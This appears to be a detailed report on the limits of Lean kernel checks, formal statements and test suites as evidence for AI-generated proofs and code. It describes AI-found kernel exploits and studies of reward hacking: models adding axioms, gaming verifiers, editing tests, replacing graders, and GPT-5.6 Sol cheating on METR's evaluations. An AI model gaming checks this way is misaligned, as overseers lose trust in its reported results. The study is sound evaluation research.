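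Tricks that add an axiom or alter the statement are fairly easy to stop, because another program can detect these changes exactly. But a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel can pass those checks, since it can have the right statement and use only permitted axioms.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

Nearly every major proof assistant has had a soundness bug. People used to find them by accident or through patient expert work, but AI systems can now search for them.

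Lean has alternative kernels as well as its official one, including lean4lean and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. These kernels let users check the same proof with several programs. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, compares them on a shared set of proofs.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that an exploit would have to work against all the independent kernels at once. The argument is good as long as the kernels have different bugs and nobody can combine those bugs in a single proof, but events in the summer put both conditions in doubt.

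The first bug in July was minor. Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator was not affected.

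Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in nearly a century. Kumar's file had no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it.

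The flaw was in how the kernel handles nested types, whose definitions contain themselves inside another type, such as a list. A family tree, for example, can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. In *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, ammkrn explains that the kernel temporarily rewrites such a definition as several definitions that refer to one another. Some types also have a *phantom* parameter, a label that nothing inside the type uses. The rewriting dropped these labels, so the kernel never checked their contents, and a malformed expression there could lead to a proof of False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but programs inside a proof file can bypass the front end.

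Comparator offered no protection because it accepts whatever the kernel accepts once its other conditions hold. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version did check the expression that Lean's kernel overlooked, but wrongly approved it because of an unrelated bug.

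skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem by De Moura. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda gap, which was fixed only a week before the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them.

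The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. Each added kernel multiplies the difficulty of fooling them all by accident, but it may only add to the difficulty of fooling them through a deliberate search. Suppose each kernel has a bug that one random proof in a million exploits. If the bugs are unrelated, only one proof in a trillion exploits both by chance. A producer who searches for each bug separately needs about a million attempts per kernel, or two million in all, and can then try to combine the two exploits in one file.

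Kernels can also share a bug. lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel, because its code for these types is a port of the official code.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, asks why Lean's kernel has to contain so much. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that another might turn up tomorrow. Lean's proof terms use recursive functions and inductive types directly, so the kernel needs rules for all of them. HOL Light builds these outside its kernel from simpler principles, and its kernel is only about 500 lines long. The Collatz bug was in the machinery that a smaller kernel would leave out. But Lean's design lets users write programs and prove things about them in the same language, and its kernel saves them a lot of work by evaluating functions directly.

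Lean's developers then audited the kernel. The August 10 release, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one other possible problem. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without an additional kernel. One was the Collatz bug, and the other was a failure to recognise some expressions that can turn out to describe propositions.

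Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which the developers blocked on August 21. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never declares unequal expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. The kernel stored successful results and chained them together, so after finding that A equals B and B equals C, it treated A and C as equal even if a direct test would have failed. That conclusion is true, but it made the result of a test depend on which tests had come before, and a carefully built definition could exploit this inconsistency. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits and that nanoda caught both.

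The next bug was in how the official kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition. When it could not determine the answer, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which disabled a safeguard and let a false proof through. Nanoda accepted the same proof, so a single flaw defeated two kernels written by different people in different languages. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

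Selsam's last report concerned memory. Lean counts the references to each object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and corrupt the object. Nanoda was safe because it does not run on Lean's runtime. The same patch also required a newer version of an arithmetic library, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes the memory manager and the arithmetic library as well as the kernel's own code.

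### What a passing proof is worth

*Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) notes that all three of Selsam's exploits required deliberately constructed input. A mathematician checking her own work in Lean is very unlikely to trigger a bug like these by accident, and the kernel is almost always right about proofs written in good faith. But until the bugs were fixed, the kernel's approval gave no assurance about a proof from a producer who knew one of them. Adamczewski and Bloom's statement that "an accepted proof is a proof" is true of Lean's logic, but of the software only if nobody has found another bug.

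Fixing a batch of bugs is weak evidence that none remain. The August 10 release fixed five soundness bugs, and eleven days later the developers closed three more routes to a proof of False that OpenAI's models had found. But the kernel's maintainers can run the same searches, and each fix removes a bug for everyone. Developers can also make the kernel smaller, as Paulson suggests, or add checks around it, as the Lean team has been doing.

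Kernel bugs are tolerable because people can repair the damage afterwards. The kernel is deterministic, so its mistakes are persistent errors, and rerunning the same version will not reveal them. But once someone has fixed the bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected version. A proof that relied on the bug will fail, while sound proofs should still pass. Rechecking requires only computing time and a stored copy of the proof, without new expert judgement.

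However, somebody has to notice the bug before it can be fixed. Readers would immediately suspect a refutation of the Collatz conjecture, but they might overlook a false lemma in the middle of a long proof whose conclusion everyone expected. Fixing the kernel also does not change a model that has already been rewarded for exploiting the bug. Its developers would have to recheck the training data and possibly retrain the model.

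These considerations already apply to proofs that nobody can read. On November 20th Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The article adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. That is a reasonable expectation for accidental bugs in separately written kernels, but the flaw that nanoda shared with the official kernel in August is an exception. Agreement between kernels with very different designs would be better evidence, especially after people have spent months trying to break them. If someone finds another bug, they can check the proof again.

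## Formal proofs: does the statement say what was asked?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check that the statement expresses the original question, because its input doesn't include the question's wording. A person or an AI model has to compare the two. Translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language is called *formalization*, or *autoformalization* when a model does it. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the original.

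Accepting a proof therefore requires checking both that the proof is valid and that its statement is what was asked, and the second check is much weaker. A producer that can't get an invalid proof past the kernel may still prove a true statement that nobody wanted. Even with Comparator, someone has to write the trusted copy of the statement.

### How a hard question becomes an easy one

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0. Lean functions must return a value for every input, and by convention that value is 0 in both cases. These conventions cause trouble only when people forget them.

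The claim that $n^2 - 2^n$ is a perfect square for infinitely many natural numbers $n$ is false, because the difference is negative from $n=5$ onwards. But if the formal statement subtracts natural numbers, negative results become 0, which is a perfect square. The formal version therefore has a proof of a few lines, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Converting both terms to integers before subtracting would restore the intended meaning, but the two versions look almost the same.

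The convention can also make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, $a - b + b$ equals $a$, but in Lean's natural numbers it equals 3 when $a=2$ and $b=3$.

A statement also becomes trivial if its hypotheses cannot all hold, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about a repeating sequence whose shortest period is $N$. The formal version had the hypothesis that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But zero is smaller than $N$, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the hypothesis was impossible to satisfy. A prover could therefore derive the conclusion without doing any of the combinatorics.

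### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that problem while auditing five collections that developers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Others have corrected, translated or split these collections, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates.

The researchers wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. When a program finds one, it tries to prove the pattern harmless and reports a finding if it can't. Of the 4,833 findings reported, 398 were mechanically certified as faults, on grounds such as a counterexample, hypotheses that cannot all hold, or an unsound axiom.

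Neither number is an error rate. The audit includes seven versions of miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted several times, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Some warnings are also false alarms, because the guarantee is present in a form the program didn't recognise. An AI model reviewed the ProverBench warnings and dismissed about a third of them. The certified faults are also unevenly spread. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, and for all 199 reports of unsound axioms.

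However, the programs miss faults that only a comparison with the problem's original wording would reveal. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its formal version leaves out the equality cases. In a ProverBench problem, the original wording gives the general solution of an equation with two of the variables swapped, so even a perfect translation would be wrong.

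Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. When people repaired the weakened statements in ProofNet, the provers' success rates fell. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on its overall score may partly cancel out.

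Errors that make a statement unprovable don't offset errors that weaken it when someone is deciding whether to accept a particular proof. An unprovable statement wastes a prover's time, but a weakened one leads to a false acceptance. Weakened statements are also more likely to be proved, because they are easier. Suppose 1,000 open problems are formalized and 5% are accidentally made trivial. A prover that solves all 50 trivial ones and 1% of the other 950 will return about 60 proofs. Only about ten of those will answer the question that was asked, even though 95% of the statements were formalized correctly.

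### When a model writes the statement

The risk is greater when the producer also writes the formal statement. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to translate mathematical problems into Lean. An output earned a reward only if the Lean compiler accepted it as well formed and another AI model judged it consistent with the original problem. This raised a small model's success rate on ProofNet from 4% to 26%, as measured by the compiler and an AI judge.

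The researchers then removed one check at a time. Without the judge, the model learned to produce the same simple statement for every problem. All of its outputs compiled, but none matched the problem it was given. For a problem about complex functions, it gave the theorem a relevant-sounding name, but the theorem stated only "False". Lean compiled it because a translation doesn't need a proof at this stage.

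Without the compiler, the model copied the problem's prose into its answer. The judge found 75% of these outputs consistent with the original, and in a sense they were, but only 0.27% of them compiled.

Keeping both checks blocked these two tricks, but the judge still made mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested judges on deliberately corrupted translations. On ProofNet, the small model they used for evaluation rejected 79.7% of them. If its errors are independent, at least one of eight wrong translations will get past it about 84% of the time. The stronger judge they used for training rejected 93.5%, which lowers that chance to 41%. To avoid this problem, they sent the judge only the first sample that compiled instead of letting it choose between samples.

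Human reviewers accepted 39% of a sample of the compiled outputs, while the evaluation judge accepted 50%. For another formalizer that had not gone through this training, the figures were 25% and 37%. The judge accepted too many outputs both times, by about the same margin, so the researchers saw no evidence that training had taught the model to fool it.

### Honest failures and invented axioms

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which they had not trained against the check, on 303 logic problems in English. Each problem has some premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. To do this in Lean, the model writes the premises as axioms and then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. It also invents the vocabulary, so nothing in a shared library limits what it can assume.

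The researchers found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. They sometimes told a model which answer to prove, even if it was wrong, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported that they had failed. When the models could choose which answer to prove, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct.

The researchers then split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it had assumed the conclusion. It added axioms more often on runs where earlier attempts at the proof had failed. A program can easily catch these additions by comparing the final file with the one from the first stage.

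DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises. In one case, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further premise linking the city to the Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Games, which made it identical to the conclusion, even though it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The two stages matched perfectly, and an AI judge missed the mistranslation.

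The finding of no systematic cheating therefore covers only cheating that the researchers' methods could detect. They looked for wrong answers, proofs of both a conclusion and its negation, and changes between the stages. A bad translation that happens to give the right answer can pass all three checks, although they also sampled some correct answers to look for such translations.

### Correcting mistakes without saying so

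Some developers want to use formalization to check a model's reasoning one step at a time. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be false, and therefore unprovable. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether formalizers preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct, and had a model subtly alter each step to make it wrong. AI judges considered 97.8% of the alterations effective, and a smaller human review broadly agreed.

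If a prover then proves the formal version of a wrong step, the formalizer has repaired or distorted the step while translating it. The researchers call this *silent correction*. In one example, a correct step used a real number $x$ with $3^x = 5$ and reached the value 45, which the altered step changed to 51. The formalizer Kimina made $x$ a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the wrong one. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the hypothesis was impossible and the wrong conclusion became provable.

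All four specialised formalizers silently corrected many of the errors. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of training formalizers to produce correct Lean statements. If every training example is a true theorem, a model that turns whatever it reads into a true theorem will do well.

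Failing the test is good evidence of a fault, but passing it proves little. The researchers point out that a formalizer could get a perfect score while discarding all the mathematics, by translating every correct step as $0=0$ and every wrong one as $0=1$.

### Looking for a second answer

In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed another test that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the statement. If a question has only one answer, a faithful formal version should be provable for only one value. So they leave the answer blank, try several values, and flag the statement if Lean accepts proofs for more than one.

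One of their examples asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The answer is 3. The formalizer left out the condition that each child gets 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean then accepted proofs of both 3 and 6. A check that tried only the correct answer would have missed the error.

Lin and colleagues applied the test to three open formalizers on competition problems with unique answers. Their provers found a proof for 46% of the statements, and the test flagged 5.4% of all statements. A flagged statement needs at least two proofs, so this is about 12% of the statements the provers could prove. Pooling these results with further runs raised the flagged share to 6.1%. For statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the share was 1.8%.

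These are minimum figures because a wrong statement may allow exactly one answer, or the prover may fail to find a second one. Training affects how often the prover succeeds. Lin and colleagues rewarded theirs during training for proving two answers at once, and in one comparison it flagged 2.7% of the statements, while a far larger prover without that training flagged 1.9%.

Leaving a gap for the answer also creates a loophole. If the task is to find all real $x$ with $x^2=4$, a prover can fill the gap with "the set of all real $x$ with $x^2=4$". Lean accepts this because the resulting statement is true. The researchers blocked this by allowing newly proposed answers only where all the candidates were whole numbers or finite decimals.

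### Models as reviewers

Proofs of two different answers are better evidence that a formal statement is unfaithful than a model's judgment is. Lin and colleagues showed 225 flagged statements to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both models classified the same 187 as unfaithful and the same 17 as faithful. When the researchers told the models that Lean had accepted two answers for each of those 17 and asked why, both changed their verdict on all of them.

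Ammanamanchi and colleagues had earlier tried GPT-5.2 as a reviewer on 92 problems with known errors. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The warnings are still useful for deciding which statements a person should read first.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model has to match each phrase of the original with the corresponding piece of Lean and mark every mismatch. Four specialists spent about eight person-months preparing 460 examples, 296 of which contained at least one defect. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score for finding defects, located every defect in 34.3% of the defective examples, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more.

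A reviewer needs to find only one real defect to reject a statement, so those figures overstate how often Astra would accept a bad one. The figures matter more for repair, since fixing one defect may leave another. It is also worrying that Astra rarely recognised when it lacked the information to decide. In a separate set of examples, the researchers withheld the surrounding text, which left some statements with several reasonable readings. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable.

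### Two well-known problems

In late 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 without human help. The proof was valid, but it didn't settle the question Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal version was weaker than that question, and that nobody had noticed until the system found an easy proof.

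The same work exposed other mistakes in the formal Erdős problems. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and problem 480 required $m$ to be non-zero instead of $n$. A strong prover is therefore a good tool for finding faulty statements, provided that somebody rereads any statement whose proof is surprisingly easy.

Even an officially worded problem can leave doubt about which question matters. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and a prize problem is to determine whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result titled "Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes", where blowup means that a solution stops being smooth. On September 21, Scientific American ran an article headlined "Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?"

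The Navier–Stokes prize problem comes in four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two say that solutions can break down, and they allow an outside force. A proof could therefore satisfy the official wording by using a carefully chosen force to cause the breakdown. That would leave open whether solutions can break down without an outside force, which many people would regard as the real question. Lean can verify a proof of any version, but people have to decide which version they wanted.

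When a formal proof accompanies a written paper, the two may prove the same theorem by different arguments. The kernel's check then supports the theorem, but readers still have to check the paper's argument themselves.

### Verified software

The same gap exists when people prove that software is correct. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input, including repeats. Even then, it does not limit the program's running time or memory use.

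Real software has many more requirements, and developers usually prove only some of them, for only part of the code. lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, had bugs that its proofs didn't cover. The bugs at the centre of a dispute over libcrux, a verified cryptography library, also lay outside its proofs. Such bugs don't refute the proofs. A typical theorem for a compression library is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem doesn't apply to a damaged or malicious file that no compressor produced, and it assumes that the software running the program works correctly.

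Users can easily miss this, because "formally verified" sounds like a description of a whole product. A more useful label would name the properties proved, the code the proofs cover and the assumptions behind them. Getting the properties right is a large part of the work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, whose developers had to revise its specification many times before it matched what they intended. They also cite studies in which specification mistakes made up a substantial share of the problems found during attempted proofs.

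### How much is there to review?

The usual defence of formal proofs is that people need to read only the statement, which is short even when the proof is long. This defence works for some theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Its formal statement uses little beyond whole numbers, addition and powers. A careful reader can check that statement in a few minutes, whether the proof has a thousand lines or 13 million.

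Other short statements depend on long definitions. The Riemann Hypothesis also fits on one line, but that line uses the zeta function. The formula for this function, $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$, works only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the hypothesis concerns zeros outside that region. The formal definition must therefore extend the function correctly. Someone who reads only the one-line statement is trusting this definition and every definition it uses.

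That trust is more reasonable when the definitions come from a standard library. Many people have used the definitions in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, to prove theorems they already knew to be true. If a definition were badly wrong, some of those proofs would probably have failed. A definition written last week for one result has no such record. If the producer wrote it, a reviewer should read it as carefully as the theorem.

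Even experts miss faults that depend on definitions and context. Feng and colleagues give the example of a linear algebra textbook that states early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers, but doesn't repeat this in a later theorem. ProofNet, a collection made by experts, included a formal version of that theorem that covered only the complex numbers, and it stayed there until other experts corrected it. GPT-6 Astra failed to match up 68.6% of the defective links that involved this kind of context.

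Formal definitions can also look unfamiliar. Mathlib defines limits with objects called filters, because these handle one-sided limits, limits at infinity and several other cases together. Most mathematicians learned a different but equivalent definition, and a reviewer who doesn't know the formal one may need a proof of the equivalence before they can judge the statement.

Reviewers can test a formal statement as well as read it. They can give an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that the hypotheses are consistent. They can prove familiar facts about a new definition, and try to prove the negation of the theorem or a second answer. Someone else can formalize the question independently, and a prover can try to show that the two versions are equivalent. This would catch most slips, though not a misunderstanding that both people share. The kernel checks the proofs in all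 these tests, so reviewers can let an AI system search for them without trusting it.

Settling the statement before the producer starts work helps, because the producer then cannot shape it to suit a proof and can exploit only the mistakes already in it. The statement of a theorem about whole numbers may contain no mistakes, but reviewing the statement for a new theory with hundreds of definitions can become a research project.

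Mistakes in the statement are also harder to repair than bugs in the kernel, because rechecking the old proofs is not enough. The old proof may not apply to the corrected statement, which may have no proof at all. Anyone who relied on the original statement then has to start again.

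## Code checked by tests

Most programs come without a formal proof, so developers rely on tests. A pass shows only that the program behaved acceptably on the tested inputs, in that run on that machine. Developers have to infer how it will behave on other inputs, and that inference is weaker if whoever wrote the program was aiming to pass the tests.

This Python function is supposed to report whether a whole number is prime:

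```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in (2, 3, 5, 7):
        if n % d == 0:
            return n == d
    return True
```

Suppose a function for detecting primes classifies the numbers from 0 to 10 correctly, and calls any larger number prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The function passes a seemingly thorough suite of 101 tests, one for each number from 0 to 100. Its first mistake is 121 (11 × 11). Below a million, it calls about 229,000 numbers prime, and roughly two thirds of them aren't. Ten extra tests on random numbers below a million would have about an 80% chance of catching an error.

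Rarer mistakes are much harder to catch this way. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, consider a program that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If testers draw $k$ inputs at random, it passes every test with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. The binary search in Java's standard library had a bug for nearly a decade. To find the middle of a range, it added the positions of the range's two ends and halved the sum. The sum could exceed the largest number the variable could hold, but only for arrays far bigger than anyone had tested.

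Nobody wrote that bug to get past a test, but a producer who knows the tests can write code that returns the right result on the tested inputs and anything on the rest. Testing every input is rarely practical. A function of a single 64-bit integer has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion tests per second.

Code optimized to pass tests can pass even when it is wrong, either because the tests miss the error or because an AI agent gains access to the tests, the grading program or a stored solution. Adding tests helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

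### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a bug report and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Tests are then run on the patched code. Some fail unless the patch fixes the bug, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. Professional programmers wrote these tests for their own use, so the tests are a fair sample of what good projects rely on.

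In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches that were meant to pass a project's tests, then ran the tests on each one. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, or about 28.5%. The model succeeded on nine of those tasks in the first round and on the other five after seeing the logs of its failed attempts. Running the model cost $6.04, or about 43 cents per weak task found. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, a wrong patch passed on 4 of 16 tasks in a single attempt.

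The samples are small, and the 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects. But more attempts or a stronger attacker could only raise the count for these tasks. The figures are shares of tasks, not of outputs, and a suite with a loophole may still reject nearly every wrong patch that an honest programmer would write.

Rajan also examined the results of 134 AI systems submitted to the benchmark. Their pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the weak tasks than on sound tasks that people had rated equally hard, which suggests that ordinary submissions benefit from weak tests too. But all the systems faced the same 49 tasks, which is a small sample of tasks, and the weak ones may be easier in ways the human ratings missed.

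### Training on weak tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on tests like these, which Rajan's audit did not show. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. The training tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, each with about three original tests and about 105 more that a later project generated. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on these exercises with the same settings, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one run and the extra tests in the other. Zhang repeated this pair of runs with five random seeds, and then with two other small models.

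The weak tests raised the main model's training reward by 8.4 percentage points but did almost no measurable harm. On 292 tasks held back from training, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance as tolerable.

The model earned reward for some wrong programs. On exercises that a quick audit had flagged as weak before training, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs.

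The share of these false acceptances did not grow during training. The untrained models already produced the same wrong results, and the wrong programs had little in common that training could reinforce. On the exercise with the largest persistent group of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models also showed no growth, although a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in one of them.

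Egashira and colleagues saw a much worse outcome when they planted a word that passed the check on every question. A test suite with scattered, accidental gaps has no such word. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about scattered gaps when the models are very small, but a larger model might find a pattern that the small ones missed.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a check with a loophole that works on every task. A model is given a description of each train's cars and told whether the train is heading east or west. It must write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

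The researchers exposed this by renaming the trains and running the same rule again, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini passed none by listing names at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The larger GPT-5 passed four this way, and the smaller GPT-5 nano passed 368. Most of the shortcuts came on the harder puzzles, so models seem to fall back on listing names when they can't find the rule.

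The models that, as far as outsiders know, hadn't been through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks never used the shortcut. Neither did two of the three Olmo models that had. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps. With the ordinary check as the reward, the score on the original trains rose above the score on the renamed ones about halfway through, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed trains as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

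Renaming easily removes this shortcut, but a wrong rule can still pass the check. Suppose the real rule concerns short cars, and every short car in the puzzle happens to be red. A rule about red cars would be wrong but would still pass, because renaming doesn't change the colours. Catching the error requires testing the rule on new trains.

### Correct code that fails

Tests also reject correct programs, sometimes more often than they accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

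In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% of audited tasks with flaws is far too high an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the full 500.

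Unfair tests also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A programmer working only from the description would have failed. Training against such a test rewards a model for finding out what the tests require, which is a bad habit to reinforce in an agent that may be able to read the tests.

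OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

### When the agent can reach the check

An agent working on a real project has to read files and run commands, and it usually runs the tests as it goes. The same access may let it alter the tests, interfere with the program that reports the result, or find a copy of the solution. Its code may then pass the tests without doing anything useful. Adding more tests doesn't help if the agent can change those too.

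In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts by altering the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected result, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so the right score was zero.

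GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short, self-contained programming problems. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that treated the tested cases specially or rigged the comparison.

Small changes to the set-up had a large effect on the rates. On the conflicting versions of the short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. These models are now a year or more old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tasks are also unusual in that the tests contradict the instructions, so a model may honestly think the tests show what the user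 wants, although under the strict prompt it was told otherwise.

Another experiment avoided that ambiguity. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems that it could solve honestly, in an environment with one loophole: the model's code could replace the function that graded it. The prompt didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model replaced the grader or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps. After training, on about 79% of new problems, the models' code failed the real tests but passed by replacing the grader. On another 14%, the models solved the problem correctly and tried to replace the grader anyway.

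Zhang's small model also trained on a faulty check, but its wrong programs had nothing in common. In this case, a single trick passed the check on every problem, and reinforcement learning made that trick the model's normal behaviour within a few hours of computing.

### Three scores for one model

Reach also makes measurement unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

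METR says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's performance therefore depended on how it treated the runs with cheating.

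| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

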